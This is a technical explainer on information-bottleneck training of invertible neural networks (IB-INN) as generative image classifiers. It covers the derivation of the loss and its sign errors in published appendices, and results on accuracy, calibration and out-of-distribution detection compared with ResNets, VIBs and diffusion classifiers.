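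The bottleneck objective cannot be applied directly to an invertible network because I(X;Z) is infinite whatever the weights, as in other deterministic networks with continuous inputs. Ardizzone and colleagues found a way to use the objective anyway. Their model, IB-INN, is a classifier that also models the density of its inputs.

### Densities from an invertible network

A normalizing flow is an invertible network g that turns pictures into outputs with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The density of a picture then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

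q(x) = q_Z(g(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here q stands for the model's densities and p for the true ones. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches volume around x. For example, if x is one-dimensional and g(x) = 2x, the input 0.5 goes to 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. The network stretches lengths by 2, so the model's density at 0.5 is 2 × 0.242 = 0.484.

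Computing the determinant of an arbitrary network with 3,072 inputs is slow, and inverting the network may be impossible. Coupling blocks avoid both problems. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, describe how they work. A block splits its input into two halves, b and a. It leaves b alone and changes a to

a′ = s(b)·a + t(b)

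where a small neural network computes the scale s and the shift t from b. With b = 1, a = 3, s = 2 and t = −1, the new value is 5. To go back, the block reads b, which has not changed, computes the same s and t, and gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The small network never has to run backwards, so it can be of any type. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales, here ln 2. Between blocks, a rotation mixes the dimensions so that every part of the picture eventually changes.

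Training minimises the average of the negative log-likelihood −ln q(x), which by the formula equals −ln q_Z(g(x)) − ln |det J(x)|. The first part is low when outputs lie near the centre of the normal distribution, and the second is low when the network spreads nearby pictures apart. Without the second part, the network could map every picture to almost the same point.

An invertible network's output must have as many numbers as its input, and the network cannot use steps such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built an invertible network for ImageNet that ends with 150,528 numbers, while the standard 50-layer residual network ends with 2,048. The invertible network has about twice as many parameters as the residual network and takes about twice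 as much computation.

### One Gaussian per class

To classify, Ardizzone and colleagues replace the single normal distribution with a mixture that has one Gaussian per class, each with variance 1 in every direction:

q(z|y) = N(μ_y, I)  and  q(z) = Σ p(y)·q(z|y)

Bayes' rule then gives the class probabilities. The determinant is the same for every class, so it cancels, and with balanced classes

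q(y|x) = exp(−½|z − μ_y|²) / Σ_k exp(−½|z − μ_k|²)

The most probable class is the one with the nearest mean. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used the same kind of mixture in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows* (2019) and noted that the boundary between two classes runs halfway between their means. They fixed the means at random positions, while Ardizzone and colleagues learned them along with the network.

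Suppose the network maps one picture to a point at a squared distance of 1 from the shirt mean and 9 from the coat mean, and another to a point at squared distances of 100 and 108. The difference is 8 in both cases, so the classifier gives both pictures a 98.2% probability of being shirts. But the log density of the second output within the shirt class is 49.5 nats lower. The classifier can therefore distinguish an ordinary shirt from something that only resembles a shirt more than a coat. Mackowiak and colleagues give this as an advantage over ordinary classifiers, whose probabilities always sum to 1 even if the input fits no class.

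With ten classes, the class probabilities depend only on the position of z along the nine directions that connect the means. The other 3,063 dimensions of the output for a CIFAR-10 picture affect its density but not its class probabilities, and a flow has to model them even though a VIB could drop them.

### Why adding noise is not enough

To make I(X;Z) finite, Ardizzone and colleagues add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to the picture before it enters the network:

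Z_ε = g(X + ε)

People who train flows already add a little noise, because pixel values come in discrete steps and a flow models continuous densities.

However, the noise alone does not give the training anything to adjust. Because g is invertible, Z_ε holds exactly the same information as X + ε, so

I(X;Z_ε) = I(X; X + ε)

The right-hand side depends on the images and on σ, but not on the network, as a reviewer of the paper by Ardizzone and colleagues pointed out. The same argument applies to the label, since I(Y;Z_ε) = I(Y; X + ε). The exact bottleneck objective therefore has the same value for every invertible network, so its gradient with respect to the network's parameters is zero.

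The network can affect the objective only because the researchers replace mutual information with what they call mutual cross-information:

CI(U;V) = E[ ln q(u,v) / (q(u)·q(v)) ]

The average is over real data, but the densities inside the logarithm are the model's. If the model's densities are right, CI equals I. For the picture and the noisy output, the two differ by a divergence:

CI(X;Z_ε) = I(X; X + ε) + D( p(x+ε) ‖ q(x+ε) )

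The divergence measures how badly the network models the density of the noisy images. It is never negative, so CI is an upper bound on I. Training can reduce CI only by reducing the divergence.

For example, suppose a single input X is standard normal, σ = 0.001, and the network multiplies X by a number a. The model's latent distribution is also standard normal, so the correct network has a = 1.

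| Network | I(X;Z_ε) in nats | Error of the density model | CI(X;Z_ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 6.908 | 0.318 | 7.226 |
| a = 1 | 6.908 | 0 | 6.908 |
| a = 2 | 6.908 | 0.807 | 7.715 |

Ardizzone and colleagues say that minimising CI encourages the network to amplify the noise, so that X is harder to recover from the output. This amplification is limited because it also pushes the outputs into the tails of the normal distribution. In the table, going from a = 1 to a = 2 doubles the noise, which lowers CI by ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but the shift into the tails raises CI by 1.5 nats.

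### The compression term becomes a likelihood

The derivation starts by splitting the cross-information into two averages:

CI(X;Z_ε) = E[−ln q(z_ε)] + E[ln q(z_ε|x)]

The network can compute the first directly, since q(z) is the Gaussian mixture. For the second, Ardizzone and colleagues use the fact that the noise is small. Near x, the network is almost linear:

g(x + ε) ≈ g(x) + J·ε

Given the picture, z_ε is therefore approximately Gaussian with covariance σ²JJᵀ. The average of its log density is minus the entropy of this Gaussian, which has a closed form:

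E[ln q(z_ε|x)] ≈ −E[ln |det J|] − d·ln σ − (d/2)·ln(2πe)

where d is the number of input dimensions. To avoid running the network on both the clean and the noisy picture, they evaluate J at the noisy one. The last two terms do not depend on the network, so they drop them. The rest is

L_X = E[ −ln q(g(x+ε)) − ln |det J| ] = E[ −ln q(x+ε) ]

This is the negative log-likelihood of the noisy picture, the usual training loss for a flow, with a mixture in place of the single normal distribution.

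The same formula can be derived without an approximation. Given x, the density of z_ε is the density of the noise divided by |det J| at the noisy picture, and taking logarithms and averaging gives the three terms above. In *Exact Information Bottleneck with Invertible Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues (2020) mention this derivation through the input space but prefer the other because they find it easier to interpret. The exact derivation answers a reviewer's question about how the leftover terms of the linear approximation could move outside the logarithm.

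### How large the dropped constant is

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 dimensions, so at σ = 0.001, the value Ardizzone and colleagues use, the dropped term −d·ln σ is about 21,200 nats. The other dropped term is −4,359 nats, so the whole constant is about 16,900 nats. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 networks that Tavakoli and Bose trained as VIBs had rates of at most 21 nats.

The cross-information is the constant plus L_X, so the constant alone does not measure the information in Z. L_X can be negative because a density can exceed 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps and the model treats all values as equally likely, L_X is about 0 and the cross-information is about 16,900 nats. That is close to the maximum of 17,034 nats that 3,072 numbers with 256 levels can hold. A better density model lowers the figure, but it stays in the thousands for natural pictures. The noise removes very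 little information because it blurs each pixel by only about a quarter of one brightness step.

### The prediction term and the whole loss

For the label, the cross-information is

CI(Y;Z_ε) = H(Y) + E[ln q(y|z_ε)] = H(Y) − CE

This is the same lower bound on label information that VIB uses. The difference is that the probabilities come from the Gaussian mixture by Bayes' rule, as in Fischer's consistent classifier, and not from a separate final layer. Leaving out H(Y), the complete loss is

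loss = L_X + β·CE

For training, the researchers divide L_X by d and use γ = β/d. They then multiply the whole loss by 2/(1 + γ), which keeps it at a similar size over a wide range of γ, so the same learning rate works throughout. At γ = 1 the loss is L_X/d + CE.

Anyone who implements this should derive L_X from the mixture and not copy the version printed in the appendix. Apart from constants, the mixture gives

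L_X = −ln Σ_k p(k)·exp(−½|z − μ_k|²) − ln |det J|

The appendix leaves out the leading minus sign, changes the sign in the exponent and divides by p(k). With one class, the two versions agree. With two balanced classes whose means are 4 apart, and an output at one of the means, the first term should be 0.69, but the printed formula gives 8.69 and penalises the network for keeping the classes apart. Mackowiak and colleagues print an expression with the same problem. These are probably slips in writing, since the appendix gives ln q(z) correctly just before.

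### The case β = 1

Bayes' rule allows one to rewrite the loss. Since ln q(x) = ln q(x|y) + ln p(y) − ln q(y|x), it equals, up to a constant,

loss = E[−ln q(x+ε|y)] + (β − 1)·CE

This has the same form as the conditional entropy bottleneck, with β − 1 as the weight on the label. At β = 1 the second term disappears, leaving class-conditional maximum likelihood, the standard way to train a generative classifier. The network then models the images of each class and is not directly penalized for misclassifying them.

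The consequences are easiest to see in the force that the loss exerts on one output. With two classes, A and B, and a picture of class A, a step downhill pushes z in the direction

(μ_A − z) + (β − 1)·q(B|z)·(μ_A − μ_B)

leaving out the determinant, which does not depend on the means. The first part attracts z to the mean of its own class. The second pushes it away from the wrong class, more strongly the more probable the wrong class is. Put the means at +2 and −2 and the output at 0.5. The wrong class has a probability of 12%. The attraction is 1.5 at every β, and the repulsion is 0 at β = 1, 0.48 at β = 2 and about 1,460 at β = 3,072. The picture also pushes the mean of the wrong class away, again in proportion to β − 1. At β = 1 it has no effect on that mean.

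Ardizzone and colleagues report that without repulsion the class means tend to collapse, so the network models the density of pictures in general rather than of each class. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* why training doesn't prevent this. With ten classes, ignoring the label adds at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to the loss. The negative log-likelihood of a picture is in the thousands, so a tiny improvement in modelling the background can outweigh a complete failure to classify. At β = 3,072 the same failure adds about 7,100 nats.

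Flows with one Gaussian per class reached 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained by class-conditional maximum likelihood, and 83.2% when trained with a heavier weight on the label. On MNIST the figures were 96.9% and 99.0%. The difference is smaller there because the class of a digit already determines most of its pixels, whereas the label "cat" tells you little about where the cat is in a photograph or how it is sitting. An experiment tested this explanation by putting photographs behind the MNIST digits. The label was still nearly as easy to predict, at 98% accuracy with the heavier weight, but the number of bits needed to describe a picture rose from 1.10 to 4.58 per pixel.

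Their reweighted loss was

−ln q(x|y)/d − ln q(y|x)

Dividing the rewritten bottleneck loss by d gives the same expression when β − 1 = d, which is γ = 1.0003 for CIFAR-10. Apart from the form of the noise, Fetaya and colleagues had therefore already used the setting that Ardizzone and colleagues later preferred. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, had maximised

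ln p(y|x) + λ·ln p(x)

which is the bottleneck loss divided by β, with the sign reversed. Their model had a single distribution for all classes and a separate linear classifier on top, and they introduced λ because pictures have so many more dimensions than labels. The bottleneck derivation mainly gave a known family of losses a new justification, and with it a reason to study the whole range of β.

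### What "asymptotically exact" assumes

Ardizzone and colleagues call their version of the objective asymptotically exact, and part of this claim concerns L_X. With enough training images and small enough noise, the average L_X on the training set is, with high probability, as close as desired to the cross-information minus the dropped constant, and so are their gradients. This holds for all weights at once, provided the inputs are bounded and the network and its derivatives are smooth and bounded. One reviewer complained that the paper did not state these conditions prominently enough, and doubted that the result about gradients would hold without them.

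In 25 networks trained with noise of size σ between 0.0001 and 1, the loss and the performance stopped depending on σ once it was below about 0.001, a quarter of a brightness step.

The other part of the claim is that the cross-information equals the true mutual information at the optimum. This requires a network flexible enough to reproduce the density of the pictures. Ardizzone and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that coupling networks can do this. Draxler and colleagues point out that the proof needs ill-conditioned networks, in which tiny changes to the input can cause huge changes in the output, and they give a proof that doesn't. They also show that flows which stretch volume by the same factor everywhere cannot reproduce every density, so the scales in the coupling blocks have to vary. These theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that training a network of ordinary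 size will find it. *VINA* (Shekhar, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) still describes guarantees on the quality of the approximation under realistic assumptions as a gap in the literature.

If each picture had one definite label and the network could take any invertible form, the coefficient β would hardly matter. The network could map the pictures exactly onto the mixture, with each class in the region around its own mean, however far apart the means were. As the means move apart, the cross-entropy approaches zero and L_X stays at its minimum, so both terms approach their best values together at every β above zero. The trade-off in an IB-INN therefore comes from the limits of real networks, much as the trade-off in a VIB with deterministic labels comes from the limits of its bounds and its encoder.

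With ordinary labels, the means kept moving apart in practice too, which made training unstable. The researchers solved this with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right class from 100% to about 95% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Separating the classes further then stops reducing the loss beyond some distance.

### The same penalty in two kinds of network

The cross-information between the picture and the output is a rate in the sense used for VIB, with the Gaussian mixture as the reference distribution. As in a VIB, it has two parts:

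rate = I(X;Z) + D( p(z) ‖ reference )

In a VIB, training can reduce the penalty by removing information or by making the codes and the reference more alike. In an invertible network, the amount of information is fixed, so the penalty can only make the codes and the reference more alike. A larger λ therefore reduces the information a VIB keeps about each picture, but makes an invertible network a better model of which pictures are likely.

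| | VIB | Invertible network |
|---|---|---|
| Information in Z about a CIFAR-10 picture | At most 21 nats in the sweep by Tavakoli and Bose | Thousands of nats at every λ |
| Very large λ | Z is empty, and all pictures look alike | A density model of pictures that neglects their classes |
| λ = 0 | The noise shrinks, and Z may keep unlimited detail | An ordinary classifier with an unreliable density |

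Accuracy falls in both networks if λ is too large. In a VIB, the penalty removes label information along with other information about the input. In an invertible network, Z always keeps the label information, but the class means no longer line up with it, because the loss puts nearly all its weight on textures, backgrounds and other details that account for most of an image's density.

The effect on unfamiliar inputs should also differ. Strong compression in a VIB can remove the feature that would have shown an image to be unfamiliar. In an invertible network, a larger weight on the penalty should sharpen the density and any score based on it, which helps only as far as density is a good guide to unfamiliarity. Calibration could improve in either, but in the invertible network the improvement would have to come from a more accurate model of each class, since there is no noisy code to average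 over.

One reviewer said this use of the bottleneck "works against the original motivation", which was to find a short description of the input. Another proposed restoring some real compression by adding the noise to the network's output instead of to the picture. In the example with one input, Z would be a·X plus noise, and I(X;Z) would be ½ ln(1 + a²/σ²). At σ = 0.001 that is 6.91 nats for a = 1 and 6.21 for a = 0.5, so changing the weight could lower the mutual information. The second reviewer suspected that this change would invalidate the proof that the cross-information is an upper bound, but might produce better models.

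## What the coefficient changed in invertible networks

In an invertible network, a larger compression weight λ cannot remove information, but it should make the network a better model of which images are likely. Ardizzone and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection by training IB-INNs on CIFAR-10 over a wide range of γ (β divided by the number of input dimensions).

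### The experiment on CIFAR-10

They varied γ from 0.02 to 50, which takes λ from about 0.016 down to 0.0000065, and also trained the two extremes. At γ = 0 the network only models the density of pictures, and as γ → ∞ it only classifies. They compared these networks with five other classifiers:

- a standard generative classifier, which is the same invertible network trained by class-conditional maximum likelihood (β = 1, or γ = 0.0003)
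- the same classifier with its class means fixed on a sphere, which forces some separation between classes
- an ordinary residual network (ResNet), with a residual block in place of each coupling block
- a VIB built on that ResNet
- an i-RevNet, which is the invertible network trained as an ordinary softmax classifier

All the networks had the same number of parameters, the same hyperparameters and the same label smoothing of 0.05.

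The measure of density is bits per dimension, the number of bits the model needs to describe a picture divided by the number of pixel values in it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, it is

bits per dimension = −ln q(x) / (d·ln 2) + 8

A model that treats all 256 levels as equally likely needs 8 bits, and a better model needs fewer. The table gives all other values in percent. MCE and ICE are two further calibration errors, explained below. Detection is the average AUROC over four sets of out-of-distribution images.

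| Network | Error | Bits per dimension | ECE | MCE | ICE | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-INN, γ = 0 | – | 4.80 | – | – | – | 74.5 |
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 10.27 | 5.25 | 0.54 | 3.25 | 1.13 | 68.8 |
| IB-INN, γ → ∞ | 8.72 | 17.27 | 0.81 | 13.94 | 5.57 | 61.3 |
| Standard generative | 61.75 | 4.81 | 4.17 | 30.58 | 15.70 | 73.9 |
| Standard generative, fixed means | 40.04 | 4.83 | 7.13 | 70.63 | 30.11 | 74.0 |
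| VIB, γ = 1 | 6.83 | – | 0.81 | 26.56 | 13.75 | – |
| ResNet | 6.51 | – | 0.76 | 29.29 | 10.92 | – |
| i-RevNet | 9.22 | – | 0.79 | 16.68 | 5.54 | – |

### The price in accuracy

Ardizzone and colleagues prefer γ = 1, where they say that error and bits per dimension are each only 10% worse than at the extremes. This is right for bits per dimension, which rise from 4.80 to 5.25, but the error rises from 8.72% to 10.27%, which is 18% more mistakes. The IB-INN at γ = 1 also makes 58% more mistakes than the ResNet.

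The gap to the ResNet is 3.8 percentage points. An invertible network trained only to classify is already 2.2 points behind, so the density term accounts for less than half of the gap, about 1.5 points.

At γ = 1 the density fit is worse by 0.45 bits per dimension, or about 960 nats per picture over 3,072 dimensions. This adds only 0.31 nats to the training loss at γ = 1, which is small compared with the gain from learning the classes. At β = 1 the same worsening in density would outweigh that gain, and the standard generative classifier gets 62% of the test pictures wrong, although its density is as good as that of the pure density model.

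At the other extreme, the density becomes meaningless. The network trained only to classify needs 17.27 bits per dimension, more than twice as many as storing the raw pixels.

### Better calibration, depending on the measure

At γ = 1 the IB-INN has the lowest calibration error by every measure in the table, but its lead varies widely. Its ECE is 0.54%, against 0.76% for the ResNet. Its MCE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, is a ninth of the ResNet's, and so is its ICE, which weights each bin's gap by the bin's width instead of its number of predictions.

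The ECE values here are not comparable with those in earlier sections, because Ardizzone and colleagues count all ten class probabilities for each picture, not only the highest. Suppose a network is 95% confident and right 90% of the time. Its usual ECE is 5%. Under their definition, the top class has a gap of 5 points and gets a tenth of the weight. The other nine classes have an average probability of 0.56% but are right 1.11% of the time, so their gap is 0.56 points, and they get nine tenths of the weight. The weighted average is 1%, a fifth of the usual ECE. If the same factor applied to the table, the usual ECE would be about 2.7% for the IB-INN and 3.8% for the ResNet.

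The IB-INN's larger lead in MCE and ICE comes from the bins in the middle of the confidence range. Most of a ResNet's probabilities on CIFAR-10 are probably close to 0 or 1, so the middle bins hold few predictions and hardly affect the ECE. MCE gives such a bin the same weight as one with thousands of predictions. The IB-INN's advantage therefore matters to someone who has to act on a 60% prediction, but it is small for the average prediction.

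Part of the advantage comes from the architecture. The MCE falls from 29.3% for the ResNet to 13.9% for the invertible network that only classifies, and the density term then lowers it to 3.3%. The comparison omits temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the second drop could have been achieved by fitting a single number after training.

As γ increased in the sweep, accuracy improved and calibration generally got worse. The calibration trend breaks at the smallest γ, where the standard generative classifiers have the worst calibration of all. Ardizzone and colleagues suggest that these classifiers' predictions are too noisy and inaccurate to benefit from a good density model.

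### Why the VIB did no better than the ResNet

The VIB's calibration was about the same as the ResNet's, with a lower MCE but a higher ECE and ICE. Ardizzone and colleagues conclude from this that the improvement is specific to generative classifiers. But their VIB hardly compressed. They say they converted its coefficient to γ but give no formula. At γ = 1 its λ would be only 0.0003, which is negligible for a VIB.

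Fischer's Fashion-MNIST networks were almost perfectly calibrated partway through training at λ = 0.5, more than a thousand times larger. The VIB in this experiment stopped converging above λ = 0.0065, and according to the paper's appendix, its training was already unreliable above 0.0016 (γ below 0.2). The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a well-trained VIB with a strong penalty would have matched the IB-INN.

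### When foreign pictures look more likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density models often fail to assign low likelihood to images unlike their training data, which makes likelihood an unreliable way to flag such images. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.46 bits per dimension on its test images but only 2.39 on house numbers from SVHN. Over 3,072 dimensions, this is a difference of about 2,300 nats in favour of the house numbers. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96. Two other kinds of density model showed the same effect. However, a flow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

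A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training pictures follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the model has learned it perfectly. The negative log density of a picture is then ½|x|² plus a constant. Pictures from the training distribution have |x|² of about 3,072. Pictures from a distribution with the same mean but half the variance have |x|² of about 1,536, so their log density is 768 nats higher. A detector that flags low densities would rank nearly all of them as more familiar than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result for house numbers similarly, using the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model.

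Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the coupling blocks. A flow assigns a picture high density when each block can predict the half of the picture it changes from the half it leaves alone. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a block can do this without identifying what the picture shows. Blocks trained only on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as well. The researchers also showed that a flow can tell two data sets apart when explicitly trained to, so the network has the capacity, but maximum likelihood training does little to encourage its use. Detection improved when they narrowed the small networks inside the coupling blocks, and when they trained the flow on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels.

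### The typicality test

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed to flag pictures that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. In the example with the standard normal distribution, the single most likely picture is the one at the mean, but the distribution almost never produces anything near it. Nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √3,072, or 55, from the mean. This shell is the typical set. Their test takes a batch of M pictures and accepts it if

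| −(1/M) Σ ln q(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the model's entropy, estimated as the average negative log density of the training pictures. They set ε to a high percentile of the left-hand side across many batches of held-out familiar pictures.

In the example, the negative log density of familiar pictures has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The foreign pictures differ from the average by 768 nats, or nearly 20 standard deviations, so the test easily detects them. Larger batches make the test more sensitive. A shift of 39 nats is one standard deviation for a single picture but five for the average of a batch of 25. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in practice foreign inputs rarely arrive in batches of their own, and that the test fails if foreign pictures get about the same densities as familiar ones.

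Ardizzone and colleagues applied the test to single images. They used four sets of out-of-distribution inputs: CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, CIFAR-10 images with a little added noise, randomly coloured line drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes, and ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Strange inputs | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
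| Rotated colours | 70.7 | 78.8 | 57.0 |
| Noise | 91.1 | 77.2 | 50.2 |
| Drawings | 85.7 | 67.3 | 90.3 |
| Shrunken ImageNet | 55.8 | 54.6 | 54.4 |
| Geometric mean | 74.5 | 68.8 | 61.3 |

The averages fall steadily with γ, but the results for individual sets don't. Rotated colours were easiest to detect at γ = 1. Drawings were easiest to detect when the network was trained only to classify, even though its density then described images very badly. Drawings probably have such unusual pixel statistics that almost any number computed from them is unusual too.

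Detection of shrunken ImageNet photographs stayed near chance at every γ. Their pixel statistics closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, so the densities should overlap, and Kirichenko and colleagues expect the test to fail in that case. ImageNet also contains many dogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so some of these pictures are not really unfamiliar. The four tests did not include the best-known failure, CIFAR-10 against house numbers.

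The ordinary networks do not model density, so the table gives no detection score for them, though their entropy could have served as one. Ardizzone and colleagues measured how much the entropy of the class probabilities rose on out-of-distribution inputs. The average rise was 0.38 for the IB-INN at γ = 1, 0.28 for the IB-INN trained only to classify, and 0.18 for the ResNet. A larger rise is not always better, because a CIFAR-10 picture with slight noise still shows a cat or a truck, and a classifier that still recognises it need not become less certain.

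### CIFAR-100

The results on CIFAR-100 are less favourable. Ardizzone and colleagues trained networks at γ = 0.1, 1 and 10, and the best compromise was at 0.1. The networks at 1 and 10 behaved almost as if they had been trained only to classify. The task is harder, so the cross-entropy is larger and dominates the loss at a lower γ.

| Network | Error | Bits per dimension | ECE | MCE | ICE | Detection |
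|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-INN, γ = 0.1 | 42.57 | 4.94 | 0.58 | 7.04 | 4.28 | 68.3 |
| IB-INN, γ → ∞ | 33.78 | 18.44 | 0.62 | 16.76 | 8.72 | 58.3 |
| Standard generative | 97.92 | 4.82 | 1.02 | 95.63 | 43.53 | 70.3 |
| ResNet | 29.27 | – | 0.65 | 20.57 | 10.16 | – |
| i-RevNet | 37.54 | – | 0.63 | 19.85 | 11.09 | – |

On CIFAR-100 the well-calibrated IB-INN is 57% accurate and the ResNet 71%, although the paper concludes that accuracy is almost the same as for standard networks on both data sets. As before, the ECEs are nearly equal and the IB-INN has a much lower MCE. The ResNet's entropy rose the most on out-of-distribution inputs, by 0.60 against 0.50 for the IB-INN. On this 100-class task, with no compromise on accuracy, the IB-INN's detection score was at or below chance on three of the four sets and 99.4% on drawings.

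### Scaling up to ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues trained the same kind of network on full-size ImageNet photographs. Their coefficient, which they call β, corresponds to γ because it weights the label term against a density term of only a few nats, which must already be an average per dimension. The table gives accuracy and detection in percent. Overconfidence is the error rate among predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by 0.3%, the highest error rate consistent with that confidence. Detection is the AUROC of a two-sided likelihood test on photographs altered in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and noise.

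| Network | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Overconfidence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | – | 2.59 | – | 77.5 |
| γ = 1 | 67.3 | 4.34 | 3.87 | 75.6 |
| γ = 2 | 71.7 | 6.14 | 4.13 | 73.6 |
| γ = 4 | 73.7 | 8.72 | 4.31 | 70.8 |
| γ = 8 | 74.6 | 12.35 | 4.73 | 65.9 |
| γ = 16 | 75.5 | 17.43 | 4.15 | 62.4 |
| γ = 32 | 76.2 | 22.68 | 4.94 | 55.8 |
| γ → ∞ | 76.3 | 47.01 | 5.12 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | – | 6.75 | – |

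The paper gives an average detection score of 67.9% at γ = 1, but its 15 individual scores average 75.6%. Averaging the individual scores in the other rows reproduces the published averages, so this report uses 75.6%. With the corrected value, detection gets worse at every step as γ rises.

Accuracy, by contrast, rises with γ. It gains 6.4 points from γ = 1 to 4, but only 2.6 from 4 to infinity. Mackowiak and colleagues consider γ = 2 the most robust setting, though its accuracy is 5.7 points below the ResNet's.

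The ECE does not distinguish the networks. It is between 0.16% and 0.17% for all of them, including the ResNet, because about 990 of the 1,000 class probabilities for each picture are close to zero and outweigh the rest. The MCE is between 3% and 6% for the invertible networks, with no trend, and 7.7% for the ResNet. Only the overconfidence measure changes with γ. Among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, about 1.2% are wrong at γ = 1, 1.5% when the invertible network is trained only to classify, and 2.0% for the ResNet. More than half of the improvement over the ResNet therefore comes from the design of the classifier, as on CIFAR-10.

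Mackowiak and colleagues attribute this to the class means. Classes that look alike have means close together, so the network cannot be certain about most pictures of either. For tabby cat against tiger cat, they calculate an expected uncertainty of 20%, which corresponds to means about 1.7 apart. At that distance, a fifth of the pictures drawn from one class would lie nearer to the mean of the other.

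The detection averages hide large differences between the alterations. At γ = 2 the AUROC was about 95% or higher for noise, fog and reduced contrast, but 31% for snow, 43% for frost and 44% for changed brightness. A score below 50% from a two-sided test means the altered pictures have more typical densities than ordinary test pictures. In networks with γ = 4 or less, features also responded mainly to patches of the picture about 64 pixels wide, no wider than the downsampling steps alone would make them. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that flows model local pixel patterns.

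Better density estimates did not make the classifier more robust. The mean corruption error (lower is better) was 98.5 at γ = 1, 83.4 when the network only classified, and 78.2 for the ResNet. Adversarial attacks needed changes about twice as large as for the ResNet, but when they succeeded at γ = 1 and 2, the network assigned 100% confidence to the wrong class.

### Newer generative classifiers

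Most recent generative classifiers use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. To classify a picture, the method adds noise to it, has the model predict that noise once for each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest error. It uses this error in place of the class-conditional density, which a diffusion model cannot compute directly.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained such models from scratch on four image datasets, and a generative language model on a dataset of online comments. Each dataset has a misleading clue or test data from a new source. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and hardly any of the blond people in the training pictures are men. The table gives percent accuracy on familiar data and on the hard cases, which are either the group classified least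 accurately or data from a new source.

| Data set | Ordinary training, familiar | Ordinary training, hard | Best of four discriminative methods, hard | Generative, familiar | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
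| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did best on all the hard cases, though by only half a point on CelebA. Li and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier stops learning once a shortcut fits most of its training examples, while a generative one still has to model the rest of the input. Adding a density term alone does not have this effect. On the comments, a network trained on both the label and the density of the text regardless of label scored 35.4% on the worst group, about the same as the 35.7% for a network trained on the label alone. The class-conditional model scored 61.4%. Generative training is not always better. In a simplified test with Gaussian data, it did better when the true feature was reliable and worse when that feature was noisy.

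Diffusion models classify well without extra weight on the label, unlike the flows that failed at β = 1. One likely reason is that diffusion training uses a reweighted bound on the density, which puts less emphasis on fine pixel detail.

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compared the released ImageNet IB-INN with newer models on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Their classifier, A-VARC+, uses a model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, from coarse to fine. Unlike a diffusion model, it can compute the class-conditional density of those tokens exactly.

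| Classifier | Accuracy | Billions of operations per picture |
|---|---|---|
| IB-INN, γ = 1 | 51.1% | 9.2 |
| Diffusion, two stages | 90.3% | 415,056 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.3% | 4,649 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 4.1 |

The IB-INN's score is hard to reconcile with the 67.3% that Mackowiak and colleagues measured on all 1,000 classes. Choosing among 100 classes is easier and raises the ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 14 points, so the IB-INN's accuracy should have risen too. Mackowiak and colleagues averaged over ten crops of each picture, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. A mismatch in how the pictures were prepared may explain it. Chen and colleagues also used the IB-INN setting with the lowest accuracy. The comparison therefore probably understates the accuracy an IB-INN can reach, though even its best setting is less accurate than the ResNet.

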